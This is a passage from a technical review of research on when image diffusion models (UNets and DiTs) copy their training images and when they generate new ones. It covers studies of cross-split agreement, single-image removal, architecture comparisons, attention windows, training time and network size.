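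They trained UNets and DiTs on these sets, and UNets on sets of 10,000 images built the same way. Models trained on the altered splits generated less similar images from the same seeds than models trained on the random splits did. The difference was especially visible between the top and bottom sets, and the effect remained with 10,000 images.

The experiment shows that training two networks on large sets of faces is not enough to make them agree. It does not completely isolate the effect of the mean and covariance, because sorting faces along one component can also change other properties, such as the kinds of background or the direction of the light. It also cannot show that networks will agree on everything in an image whenever their training sets have the same mean and covariance.

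The linear theory only partly predicts how much two models' images will differ for a given seed. Using only the covariance and n, Wang and colleagues predicted which seeds would produce the largest differences between two UNets trained on 30,000 faces each at 64 × 64 pixels. Over 1,000 seeds, the rank correlation between predicted and observed differences was 0.33, where 1 would mean a perfectly predicted order. Chance would almost never produce this value with so many seeds, but most of the variation between seeds remains unexplained. A similar prediction for single denoising steps of linear denoisers had a correlation of 0.94.

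A larger failure was that the theory greatly underestimated how much deep networks differ from one another. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to the networks' nonlinear behaviour, which the theory omits. The correlation also collapsed for models that copied their training images, as expected, because a linear denoiser cannot memorise individual images. The linear theory therefore helps explain why models agree about an image's broad layout once copying has stopped, but not why it stops.

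### Removing one image at a time

Training on disjoint splits replaces every training image at once. To test whether one particular image affected an output, a researcher can remove that image from the training set and generate again with the same noise. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Nature Communications, 2026), Dai and Gifford did this for every training image. They call the largest resulting change in an output that output's counterfactual radius. If the radius is small, no single training image was necessary for the output.

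Retraining a model for each of 100,000 images would take far too much compute, so Dai and Gifford built each model from several smaller diffusion models and averaged their outputs. Each component trained on a different subset of the images. To remove an image, they switched off every component that had trained on it.

Four components are enough for six images if each image goes to a different pair of components. Suppose image A goes to components 1 and 2. Switching those off removes all influence of A. Every other image goes to at least one of components 3 and 4, so each keeps some influence. With 20 components and 10 per image, there are 184,756 combinations, enough to give each image in a very large training set its own.

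They built 24 such ensembles from seven image datasets, with between 256 and 162,770 training images. The average counterfactual radius fell as the training set grew, a trend they call attribution decay. The fall approximately followed a power law, which fit well for pixel distances (R² = 0.85) and less well for distances in the features of OpenCLIP, a network trained on images and captions (R² = 0.59). The radius also fell as the training set grew when they removed all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist.

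Several checks address other explanations for the decay:

- An ensemble might hide the influence of single images by averaging. They therefore trained 1,282 ordinary models on 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, with a separate model for every omitted image. The radius still fell.
- One image is a smaller share of a larger training set. They divided a dataset of digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that the share stayed constant. The radius still fell as the number of images rose from 256 to 8,192.
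- Images in the larger sets usually had fewer presentations. With equal numbers of passes through 10,627 and 162,770 faces, the radius was still smaller for the larger set.

The method also shows when a nearest neighbour is misleading. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated an output whose nearest training image was a fifteenth-century painting of a man in prayer. Removing the works of the artist credited with that painting changed the output considerably. For an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the nearest training image to one output was a landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left the output almost unchanged, so the resemblance did not depend on training on that landscape. Such false attributions became more common as training sets grew.

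A small radius is weaker evidence of generalisation than agreement across disjoint splits, because all but one of the training images stay the same. Duplicates can also hide copying, because the model can still reproduce a photograph after one copy is removed if another remains in the training set. Dai and Gifford suspect that a broader kind of redundancy, in which features recur across many images, causes attribution decay. They expect that removing duplicates could make outputs easier to attribute.

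Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing an output to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for current diffusion models. They extrapolate from a trend measured on up to 162,770 training images to commercial models trained on as many as a billion. The trend also describes only typical outputs, and they note that models of that size still produce near-copies, at a rate of around one in a million.

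### How much an image reveals about its training set

Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, combine these ideas in one quantity, model information, which measures how much a generated image reveals about which of many independently trained models produced it. It is one bit when two equally likely models copy disjoint training sets, because a single output identifies its model, and zero when the models are identical. They estimate it by comparing each model's score with an average of the models' scores, weighted by how likely each model is to have produced the noisy image, and adding up the squared differences over noise levels. Like cross-split agreement, it measures variance and cannot detect an error that all the models share. The researchers trained four UNets on ImageNet for each combination of network size and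 training-set size, using 10 to 100,000 images. Model information was high while the networks copied, fell gradually through the transition, and then decreased in proportion to 1/n towards a floor set by random differences between training runs and by estimation error. Just after copying stopped, the outputs were new but blurred, and FID temporarily worsened, much as Pan and Kern's maps were least accurate at that point. For a larger network trained on 250,000 images, model information was within 7% and FID within 15% of the values predicted by a formula fitted only to smaller networks, and the one-third rule found no copies, as predicted.

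## Do UNets and DiTs stop copying at different training-set sizes?

UNets and DiTs both copy small training sets and generate new images from large ones, but it is hard to tell whether the architecture itself changes the training-set size at which they stop copying. Two networks that use the same amount of computation can differ several-fold in their number of parameters, and they may also need different amounts of training. Three studies have compared a UNet directly with a transformer, each controlling for different factors and using a different measure. In two of them the transformer did better on small training sets, but in the third it did worse than the UNet until the training set reached 65,536 images.

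### Equal computation

An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, compared a DiT with a UNet that needs almost the same number of arithmetic operations per image. They left out the DiT's usual compression step and made every pixel of a 32 × 32 image a separate token, so both networks worked directly on pixels. They trained both networks for 400,000 steps, with 64 images per step, on sets of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 images.

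Their measure is the PSNR gap, which shows how much better a denoiser cleans its training images than test images. At noise level σ it is

gap(σ) = max(PSNR on training images − PSNR on test images, 0)

The range of pixel values cancels in the subtraction, so a positive gap equals 10 · log₁₀(test error / training error). At 3 dB, the test error is about twice the training error, and at 1 dB it is 26% larger. An and colleagues used 300 training images and 300 test images at 50 noise levels.

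A denoiser that copies perfectly has a very large gap between training and test performance at low noise, because it restores training images almost exactly but replaces a test image with a different picture. At very high noise, the gap disappears because the denoiser returns roughly the average image for both training and test images.

With 1,000 and 10,000 training images, the DiT had a much smaller gap than the UNet. With 100,000, both gaps were small and nearly equal. The results hardly varied across three shuffles of the dataset. An and colleagues conclude that the DiT generalises better when data are scarce.

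However, the UNet has 110 million parameters, while the DiT's 12 blocks have only about 14 million. That estimate assumes standard DiT blocks, which have about 18d² weights each, where d is the length of each token's vector (252 here). Pham's larger UNets kept copying up to larger training sets than the smaller ones did, so a network with an eighth of the parameters might show a smaller gap whatever its architecture. The gap is also measured on single denoising steps, so it does not measure how many generated images are copies.

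### Equal parameter counts

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, matched the number of parameters instead, comparing a UNet with 42.7 million parameters to a UViT with 44.2 million. A UViT is a transformer similar to a DiT, but with links between early and late blocks like those in a UNet.

Their measure, the probability flow distance (PFD), compares two distributions p and q by the images that each produces from the same noise seeds:

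PFD(p, q) = √( average over seeds of ‖Ψ(Φₚ(seed)) − Ψ(Φ_q(seed))‖² )

Φₚ is the sampling map for p. They used SSCD as Ψ, which converts the image into features. If Ψ leaves the image unchanged, the PFD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

They computed a memorisation error and a generalisation error for each model. The memorisation error is the PFD between the model and the empirical denoiser, so it is zero for a model that copies exactly as the minimiser of the loss would. The generalisation error is the PFD between the model and the distribution the training images came from.

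In the example with training points at −1 and +1, suppose the points came from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let z be the seed divided by its standard deviation. The true sampling map returns z, and the empirical denoiser returns +1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as z. The squared PFD between them is the average of (|z| − 1)², which is 0.40, so the PFD is 0.64. An exact copier therefore has a memorisation error of 0 and a generalisation error of 0.64, while a perfect model has a memorisation error of 0.64 and a generalisation error of 0. A model that always returns 0 has an error of 1 on both measures.

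Nobody knows the true sampling map for photographs, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a UNet on CIFAR-10 and treated the distribution it generates as the truth. They trained the two networks under comparison on 64 to 65,536 images generated by this "teacher", and compared outputs from 10,000 seeds.

The UViT had a higher memorisation error than the UNet with 64 to 1,024 training images, and a higher generalisation error with 2,048 to 32,768. It came closer to the teacher than the UNet did only with 65,536 images. Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest that the UViT has a lower effective capacity, and point out that transformers also tend to generalise poorly from small datasets in image classification.

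The UViT could have returned training images as often as the UNet despite its higher memorisation error, because that error also depends on which seed produces which image. In the two-point example, a model that sends positive seeds to −1 and negative seeds to +1 returns only training points, but its memorisation error is 2. A nearest-neighbour test would count those outputs as copies.

There is no sign that students gain a large advantage from resembling their teacher. In a separate check, Zhang, Huang and colleagues swapped the teacher and found a generalisation error of about 0.7 for every teacher-student pairing of their standard diffusion model and the UViT.

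### Agreement between splits

Wang and colleagues compared cross-split consistency in UNets and DiTs. The average squared pixel difference between paired outputs was smaller for DiTs at every training-set size from 300 to 30,000. The researchers trained both architectures for the same number of steps with the same batch size, but did not match their parameter counts or computation.

Lower contrast can produce the same result. If two outputs are equally bright on average, lowering the contrast of both from 0.25 to 0.20 reduces their squared difference by 36%, even if their correlation stays the same. The DiTs' advantage could therefore come partly from lower contrast in their outputs. Measuring the correlation between the paired images would help separate the two effects.

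With enough data, architecture matters less. From the same seed, a UNet trained on one set of 30,000 faces at 32 × 32 pixels and a DiT trained on a different 30,000 generated visibly similar faces. Across 512 seeds, the outputs of the four networks (one UNet and one DiT trained on each set) were closer to each other than to their nearest training images.

### Whether the results conflict

Marion and Wu restricted their own experiments to UNets because they considered a controlled comparison of architectures "delicate". The three studies illustrate the difficulty.

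| | An and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhang, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | DiT, 12 blocks | DiT, 6 blocks | UViT |
| Held equal | Computation per image, training steps | Training steps | Parameters, passes through the training set |
| Presentations per image, n ≈ 1,000 | 25,600 | 12,800 | 1,000 |
| Presentations per image, n ≈ 10,000 | 2,560 | 1,280 | 1,000 |
| Measure | PSNR gap | Difference between outputs from disjoint splits | PFD |
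| Result for the transformer | Smaller gap at 1,000 and 10,000; about equal at 100,000 | Smaller difference at every size | Further from exact copying up to 1,024; further from the teacher at 2,048 to 32,768; closer at 65,536 |

The results would be consistent with each other if the transformers fitted their small training sets less closely than the UNets did. Suppose a UNet has an error of 0.010 on training images and 0.016 on test images, and a transformer has errors of 0.018 and 0.020. The transformer's PSNR gap is 0.5 dB, compared with 2.0 dB for the UNet, but the transformer is worse at denoising new images. Zhang, Huang and colleagues similarly note that even an untrained network can show a small difference between training and test loss.

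A loose fit could also make models trained on disjoint splits agree more, because each depends less on its own training images. A transformer with low variance and high bias would agree well across splits but could still be further from the true distribution. Nobody has tested this explanation by applying all three measures to the same set of networks.

Training length may matter as much as architecture. Hunt and colleagues trained UNets and DiTs on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CelebA and compared them with a theoretical model that uses only local patches. UNets came closest to that model after 10 passes through the data, and DiTs after 30. If DiTs generally learn more slowly, the two architectures will be at different stages after the same amount of training.

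Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained every model for 1,000 passes through its training set, in batches of 128, so a model with 1,024 training images received 8,000 updates and one with 65,536 received 512,000. The UViT may therefore have overtaken the UNet at 65,536 images because it had enough updates, enough images, or both. Training the networks on smaller sets for 512,000 updates would help to distinguish these possibilities, although the extra passes could also lead to copying.

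### Oscillating patterns in UNets

UNets and DiTs may generalise for different reasons, whether or not they stop copying at the same training-set size. Each has an inductive bias, meaning that its design and training favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for the UNet's bias in its Jacobian, the matrix J(x) that lists how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Their UNets have no additive constants, so D(x) = J(x)x. If J is approximately symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and the denoiser's output is

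D(x) = Σₖ λₖ · (x · eₖ) · eₖ

The UNet thus splits the noisy image into patterns eₖ, which depend on the image, and multiplies each by a factor λₖ. A factor near 1 keeps the pattern, and a factor near 0 removes it as noise. The linear denoiser in the previous section does this too, but uses the same patterns for every image.

In UNets trained on 100,000 faces, these patterns are ripples that follow the contours of the picture and also spread through its smooth regions. Finer ripples have smaller factors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

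Such patterns suit photographs, which mostly consist of smooth regions separated by contours. If 100 of 3,072 patterns can describe a picture well, a denoiser that keeps only those 100 preserves the picture but only about 3% of the noise, because the noise is spread evenly over all the patterns. The same preference can also make denoising worse. The UNet trained on pictures of disks kept noise that an ideal denoiser would have removed, apparently because it used ripples where five specific kinds of change would have been enough.

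An and colleagues repeated the analysis on a standard colour UNet and on their DiT. They used the derivatives of the predicted noise, which have the same eigenvectors as those of the estimated clean image because that estimate is the noisy image minus a multiple of the predicted noise. The UNet's leading eigenvectors reproduced the shapes in the input image when it was trained on 10 images, but showed the ripples when it was trained on 100,000.

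The DiT's eigenvectors looked like random, sparse patterns at both training-set sizes, and its eigenvalues changed much less than the UNet's. A denoiser can therefore generalise without visible ripples in its eigenvectors. An and colleagues go further and conclude that DiTs generalise by a fundamentally different mechanism from UNets.

The eigenvectors alone only weakly support that stronger conclusion, because two functions can have nearly equal values but very different derivatives. For example, x and x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second ranges from −9 to 11. Wang and colleagues' UNets and DiTs generate similar faces, which suggests that the two architectures can learn nearly the same sampling map. The DiT's Jacobian may contain small, rapid variations that obscure a broader structure shared with the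 UNet.

### Attention to nearby tokens in DiTs

An and colleagues looked for the DiT's bias in its attention maps instead. With one token per pixel of a 32 × 32 image, the attention weights form a 1,024 × 1,024 table. Each row holds one token's weights over all the tokens, and these add up to one.

In a DiT trained on 10 images, the rows of the attention map were similar because each token drew on roughly the same combination of tokens, wherever it was in the image. In DiTs trained on 1,000 and then 100,000 images, the weights concentrated increasingly around each token's own position. This appears as several diagonal lines in the attention map because vertically adjacent pixels are 32 places apart in the list of tokens. The maps also looked similar for different input images, so the pattern seems to be a property of the trained network.

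Training on more images could cause both local attention and generalisation, so this correlation does not show that local attention causes generalisation. To test this, An and colleagues forced some layers to use local attention and measured the effect.

### Restricting the attention windows

They restricted attention in the first six of the DiT's twelve layers to windows of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and so on up to 13 × 13 pixels. Each token could therefore draw on at most 9 of the 1,024 tokens in the first layer and at most 169 in the sixth. Attention in the last six layers still covered the whole image. The change reduced the computation but left the number of parameters the same.

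The windows reduced the PSNR gap at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training images. This held for DiTs of two sizes and for six image datasets: CelebA, ImageNet, and the churches, bedrooms, bridges and towers from LSUN.

The effect on FID depended on the training-set size. The table gives FID (lower is better) for the smaller DiT, including variants that place the windows elsewhere or change their sizes.

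| Attention windows | CelebA, 10,000 | CelebA, 100,000 | ImageNet, 10,000 | ImageNet, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.69 | 2.63 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
| 3 × 3 to 13 × 13, first six layers | 8.46 | 2.55 | 43.9 | 18.1 |
| 3 × 3 to 13 × 13, every other layer | 11.89 | 2.50 | 37.6 | 18.4 |
| 3 × 3 to 13 × 13, last six layers | 18.07 | 2.43 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| All 5 × 5, first six layers | 12.98 | 2.33 | 40.7 | 17.9 |
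| 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, first nine layers | 7.23 | 3.10 | 29.3 | 23.8 |

Restricting layers to windows can compensate for limited training data, but it worsens results once there is enough data. With 10,000 images, the standard windows in the first six layers improved FID by 13% on CelebA and 17% on ImageNet. With 100,000, they improved it by 3% on CelebA and worsened it by 4% on ImageNet. Narrower windows in nine layers improved FID by 25% on CelebA and 44% on ImageNet with 10,000 images, but worsened it by 18% and 37% with 100,000.

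An and colleagues computed FID against the training images, so copying alone could lower it. But copying probably doesn't explain the improvement at 10,000 images, because the PSNR gap also fell, and more copying should have increased it.

Making attention local did not always help. The same six windows placed in the last layers nearly doubled FID on CelebA with 10,000 images, and could make the PSNR gap larger than in an unrestricted DiT. Six 5 × 5 windows in the first layers also worsened FID on CelebA, though they improved it on ImageNet. Local processing in the early layers followed by access to the whole image seems to work best, but the size of the benefit depends on the dataset in ways that do not follow from the locality argument.

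Two other changes tested whether any restriction on the network would work as well as local attention windows, but neither narrowed the PSNR gap as much. When two of the blocks reused the weights of two others, FID on CelebA with 10,000 images improved by 9%, close to the 13% from local windows, but the gap barely narrowed. When the first three layers had to build their attention maps from 50 fixed patterns, FID worsened by 17% and the gap did not shrink.

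Locality does not explain why the DiT had a smaller PSNR gap than the UNet. Convolutions are local by design, so the UNet should have had the smaller gap if locality were the deciding factor. The UNet also had many more parameters, which may have outweighed that advantage.

### The missing transition curves

To find the training-set size at which each architecture stops copying, researchers would need to count copies from both over a fine range of sizes and compare them with a control split. Wang and colleagues come closest, because their two-set comparison covers both architectures. But their training-set sizes are spaced about a factor of three apart, so the two stopping points could differ by almost that factor and still fall between the same two sizes. Any difference could also arise because the networks were not matched.

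Other comparisons from 2026 do not fill this gap. *The Geometry of Memorization* (2026) trains both architectures on eight CIFAR-10 subsets of 50 to 12,000 images, with two runs at each size. These sizes are more finely spaced, but the DiT has about 5.6 million parameters and the UNet about 2.0 million. The study also measures how sensitive the generation process is to small changes, and does not compare outputs with held-out images. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer, memorises substantially less on the paper's benchmark than the UNet-based versions 1.4 and 2.0. Only 32 prompts met the study's criterion for memorisation in version 3. These commercial models also differ in their training data, so the result cannot be attributed to architecture alone, and the paper leaves a systematic study of memorisation in DiTs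 to future work.

A fair test is difficult to design because a DiT and a UNet are hard to match in both parameters and computation. An and colleagues' DiT used as much computation as a UNet with eight times its parameters, because it processed every pixel as a separate token. Larger patches would reduce the number of tokens and allow more parameters for the same computation, but they would also change how finely the network represents the image. Wang and colleagues tried 4 × 4 patches on 64 × 64 faces and abandoned them because they performed worse. A more practical test would train DiTs of several sizes, some matching the UNet in parameters and others in computation, and count copies throughout training. If the DiTs all stopped copying at larger training sets than the UNet, or all at smaller ones, the difference in size could no longer explain the gap.

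## How do model size and training time move the transition?

Marion and Wu's model, trained on 2,048 images, first generated new pictures and later, in the same run, near-copies of its training images. Whether a training set is large enough to prevent copying therefore depends partly on the number of training steps (updates of the network's weights). It also depends on the network's size, because a larger network learns in fewer steps and can represent more complicated functions.

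### New images first, copies later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when good images and copies appear during training. They trained UNets with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale images of celebrity faces, each 32 × 32 pixels. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images, computed FID against test faces and counted copies with the one-third rule.

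FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the training-set size. The step at which copying began, called the memorisation time, grew in proportion to n:

memorisation time ≈ 300n steps

For 1,024 faces, this gives about 307,000 steps, which is consistent with the images that model generated. None were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% were after 1.62 million.

The two times are equal when 300n = 100,000, which is at about 330 images. With fewer images, copying begins before the pictures are at their best. With more, the model generates good new images for a period that lengthens with n, from about 200,000 steps for 1,024 images to 2.9 million for 10,000. Ending training within this period is called early stopping.

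Extrapolated to 32,768 faces, the formula gives 9.8 million steps as the start of copying. Bonnaire and colleagues trained a model on that set for 11 million steps, and at the end its denoising loss on test images was still close to its loss on training images. With smaller sets, the two losses had clearly separated some time before the first copies appeared.

The formula also describes only when copying starts. Each model's share of copies was divided by its share at the end of the run and plotted against steps divided by n. The curves for different training sets rose together when steps divided by n was about 300. Dividing by the final share removes differences in how much the models eventually copied, which varied with n.

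### Does repetition explain the delay?

Each step used a batch of 512 images, so after 300n steps every image in a large set had appeared 300 × 512, or 153,600, times, regardless of n. Perhaps a network copies an image once it has trained on it enough times, and a larger set takes longer because each image appears less often.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation on sets of 128 to 512 faces by using the whole training set in every step, so each image appeared exactly once per step. If only the number of presentations mattered, all the models should have begun copying at the same step. Instead, the memorisation time grew in proportion to n, so an image in a set of 512 needed about four times as many presentations as one in a set of 128.

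A likely reason is that each training step follows the gradient of the loss averaged over all n training images. A change to the weights that improves denoising only near one face lowers just one of the n terms in this average. Its effect on the average is therefore n times weaker than that of a change that improves denoising for all faces, however often that one face appears during training.

### Why detail specific to the training set comes last

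Bonnaire and colleagues also analysed a simplified network for which they could calculate the learning speeds. It estimates the score of a noisy image x as

s(x) = A · φ(Wx/√d) / √p

Here d is the number of values in each image and φ is a fixed S-shaped function. The matrix W has fixed random weights and turns the image into p features. Training adjusts only A, which combines the features, so researchers call this a random-features model. The training images are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution.

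The output is linear in A, so the squared error is quadratic in A, and gradient descent splits into independent modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ, which depends on how the features vary together over the noised training images. The remaining error in a mode shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to λ, so learning the mode takes time proportional to 1/λ.

When p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the eigenvalues that affect the loss fall into two groups. There are d large ones, of order p/d, which belong to the structure of the whole distribution. About n small ones, of order p/n, belong to the particular training set. Their ratio is

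(p/d) / (p/n) = n/d

Learning the specifics of the training set therefore takes about n/d times as long as learning the distribution. Doubling n doubles the time needed to learn those specifics without changing how soon the model generalises. By the time the error in a fast mode has fallen by 99%, the error in a mode ten times slower has fallen by 37%, and in one a hundred times slower by only 4.5%.

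In a real denoiser, the slow part corresponds to the sharp jumps of the empirical denoiser. For the two training points at −1 and +1, the best output is tanh(x/σ²), whose slope at zero is 1/σ², which is 1 at σ = 1 and 100 at σ = 0.1. Neural networks generally learn smooth functions before steep ones (spectral bias). Halfway through training, the network has learned a smooth curve close to the true score, but not yet the jumps that would send each seed to a training image.

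*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) extended the account from Gaussian data and fixed features to trained UNets. It used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one noisy image changes the network's output for another. The kernel's eigenvalues also formed a fast group and a slow group. Adding a penalty that acted only on the slow group made the UNets copy less. This is stronger evidence than the matching timescales because it shows what happens when the supposed cause is changed.

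In their theory, the slow group appears only if training adds noise to the same image more than once. With one noisy version per image, the problem resembles ordinary supervised learning. George, Veiga and Macris, in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, likewise found that the number of noisy versions per image helps determine whether a random-features model memorises. A model must therefore be trained on its images repeatedly before it can copy them, but the number of repetitions alone does not determine when copying starts.

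### Larger networks and colour images

The proportional delay also appears in much larger networks. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained UNets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. The losses on training images and unseen images fell together at first, then separated as copying began, at a step roughly proportional to the number of training images. After 262,144 steps, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest set and 100% for the smaller ones. Stopping early on the largest set produced a model with an FID of 5.4 and no copies under the one-third rule.

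The factor of 300 did not hold for this network. By that factor, copying would start at 4.9 million steps for 16,384 images, but the network was already producing copies after about a twentieth of that. Bonnaire and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while most diffusion models use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. When they tried Adam on small artificial datasets, the memorisation time was still proportional to n, but both good samples and copies appeared after far fewer steps.

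Favero and colleagues also measured cross-split consistency during training, by training two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generating images from both with identical noise. The paired images were nearly the same early in training, but diverged when the models began copying and each model's images moved towards its own training faces. Models can therefore agree with far fewer than 100,000 training images if training stops before copying begins.

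However, the early faces had visible inconsistencies, so the two models shared errors as well as correct features. Favero and colleagues studied this problem using strings of symbols generated by a layered grammar, in which rules combine symbols into groups and groups into larger groups. Their model learned only the lower-level rules before it began to copy when the training set was moderate, but learned the whole grammar first when the set was larger. Early stopping can therefore prevent copying in both cases, but it produces a model that has learned the whole grammar only when the training set is large enough.

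### Batch size, learning rate and image quality

Marion and Wu varied four settings separately in UNets trained on CIFAR-10. They defined the start of memorisation as the step at which the test loss begins to rise above the training loss. They measured quality by the sliced Wasserstein distance between generated and real images, and recorded its best value before that step.

| Setting increased | Range | Start of memorisation | Best quality beforehand |
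|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set size | 2,048 to 16,384 images | Later, in proportion to n | Better |
| Network size | 3 million to 201 million parameters | Earlier | Better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 images | Earlier, in inverse proportion to batch size | Worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Not brought forward in proportion to the rate | Better |

More data and a larger network both improve quality, but more data reduces memorisation while a larger network increases it. Marion and Wu conclude that the ratio of network capacity to training-set size cannot explain the results by itself. Enlarging the network and removing data both raise this ratio, but they have opposite effects on quality.

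The batch results are hard to reconcile with the full-batch experiment on faces. When Marion and Wu made the batch four times as large, memorisation began after a quarter as many steps, and so after the same number of presentations per image. If the number of steps before memorisation were always proportional to the training set size n divided by the batch size, it would be the same for every n in full-batch training, but Bonnaire and colleagues found that it varied with n.

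The two studies covered different ranges of batch size, though. The gradient is noisy with 16 images per batch, so a larger batch makes each step more accurate, but with several hundred images the gradient may already be accurate enough that adding more makes little difference. Neither study tested this explanation by varying the batch size over the whole range.

A high learning rate, which makes the weights move further in each step, might in theory prevent copying altogether. Suppose the loss near its minimum is hw²/2, where w is the distance of a weight from its best value and h is the curvature. One step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. If ηh is greater than 2, each step moves the weight further from the minimum, so gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η. The weights that reproduce the empirical denoiser tend to lie in a sharply curved minimum, and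 a high learning rate can therefore keep training from settling there.

*Taking a Big Step* (2025) develops this argument about curvature and illustrates it with ten points in the plane and a two-layer network. In that example, a small learning rate led to samples close to the training points. In Marion and Wu's image models, a higher rate also delayed memorisation when measured against the distance the weights could have moved. But the higher rate improved image quality well before training ended, and the argument does not yet explain that improvement because it applies only to where training finally settles.

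In Marion and Wu's default run, two measures of image quality, FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. This was their most unexpected finding, as they had expected both measures to fall while the model learned and to rise once it began to overfit. During the rise, the model had a low training loss but generated images whose statistics were far from those of real ones. Copying may contribute to the second fall, since copies match real images closely, but it does not explain the rise.

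Marion and Wu suspected that the network learns to remove strong noise before weak noise, and that image quality drops in between. They separated the loss by noise level and found no pattern that supported this. They did not see the double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, although they point out that Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curve for 1,024 faces has the same shape. The last step before copying starts may therefore not produce the best images, so anyone who uses early stopping needs to track image quality as well as copying.

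### Width and the three regimes

Bonnaire and colleagues varied the size of their UNet by changing its base width, the number of feature channels in the first stage. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. With twice the width, the model needed half as many training steps to start producing good images, and half as many to start producing copies of training images. The table applies this scaling to the figures for width 32.

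| Base width | Parameters | Good images appear after | Copying begins after | Largest n with copying at 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | about 200,000 steps | about 600n steps | about 1,700 |
| 32 | 4 million | about 100,000 steps | about 300n steps | about 3,300 |
| 64 | 16 million | about 50,000 steps | about 150n steps | about 6,700 |

The two times meet at a training-set size near 330 whatever the model's width, because the width cancels out. Wider models still have fewer training steps between the two times. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports the same narrowing on data from an artificial grammar, where larger models, up to a certain capacity, spent less time generating new strings before they began to copy.

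From these results and earlier theory, Bonnaire and colleagues divide the possible combinations of n and parameter count into three regimes:

- **Memorisation.** The training set is so small that the model copies by the time its images become good.
- **Dynamical regularisation.** The network could represent the empirical denoiser, and would copy if training continued long enough, but stopping early gives good new images.
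- **Architectural regularisation.** The training set is so large that the network cannot represent the empirical denoiser, so it does not copy however long it trains.

The researchers located the edge of the copying region, the smallest training set that gave no copies, at three training times. The edge was at a few hundred faces when good images first appeared, moved to a larger set after three times as many steps, and to a still larger one after eight times as many. They expect it to approach a fixed limit as training continues indefinitely. For training sets larger than that limit, only the architecture would prevent copying.

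The experiments did not reach the training-set size above which a network cannot memorise its data, however long it trains. In the random-features model, this limit is where the number of training examples n equals the number of parameters p. If the same were true of UNets, the network with 4 million parameters could eventually memorise up to 4 million faces, far more than anyone has trained it on. Real networks may reach their limit at a much smaller n.

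### The transition at a fixed number of steps

A reported transition size depends on more than the images, as the last column of the table shows. The faces are the same in every row, but after a million steps the largest set that a model has begun to copy ranges from about 1,700 to 6,700 images. Training for twice as long doubles each of these numbers. Wang and colleagues found their boundary of between 1,000 and 3,000 faces in runs of 50,000 steps with a particular network, and longer runs could move it to larger sets.

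The scaling implies that four times as many parameters should double the transition size if the number of training steps is fixed. Two studies changed network size under this condition, so their results can be compared with the prediction. In Pham's comparisons, the spurious peak moved by a factor of 2.3 for CIFAR-10, which is close to the predicted doubling, but by only 1.25 for churches.

Pan and Kern trained all their UNets for 200,000 steps, and the wider networks needed more hydrogen maps in the training set before they generated new ones. Doubling the width increased the transition size, but by less than a factor of two. With 1,024 training maps, 84% of the maps generated by the wider network were novel, compared with 100% for the narrower one. If the transition size had doubled, the wider network would have generated only about 34% novel maps, as the narrower one did with 512 training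 maps.

Every network trained for the same number of steps, with 32 maps per step, so each map in the set of 64 appeared 100,000 times and each map in the set of 32,768 appeared about 195 times. The experiment shows that width matters at a fixed number of steps, but not whether greater width lets a network store more maps or only learn them sooner.

### How many images can a network memorise?

Copying falls as the training set grows even when every image is shown about the same number of times. Gu and colleagues trained each model on CIFAR-10 for 40,000 passes through its training set, ten times the usual length. Copies made up 92% of the output with 1,000 images, 61% with 2,000 and about 10% with 5,000. With a fixed number of passes, the number of training steps grows in proportion to n, as the memorisation time does, so every model should have been about equally far past the start of copying.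 The fall in copying therefore can't be explained by a later start alone.

Training time accounts for only part of the transition. Marion and Wu found that once copying begins, it also spreads more slowly when the training set is larger, and a network may be unable to store all of a large set.

Gu and colleagues measure a model's capacity to memorise as the largest training set for which at least 90% of the generated images are copies of training images. For a UNet with 128 channels, this was about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For one with 320 channels and 219 million parameters, it was about 5,000.

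Adding layers at each resolution was much less effective, raising the memorisable number at first and then lowering it. The deepest network had 138 million parameters but could memorise only between 1,000 and 2,000 images. Small design choices also mattered. Two UNet variants, both with full links between matching stages, were trained on the same 1,000 images. One copied training images more than 90% of the time, and the other about 45%. Parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to how much a network will memorise.

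Image size also had a large effect. Shrinking the images from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 pixels raised the number of training images the model could memorise from about 1,000 to just over 4,000, and at 8 × 8 it was about 8,000. More varied images were slightly harder to memorise.

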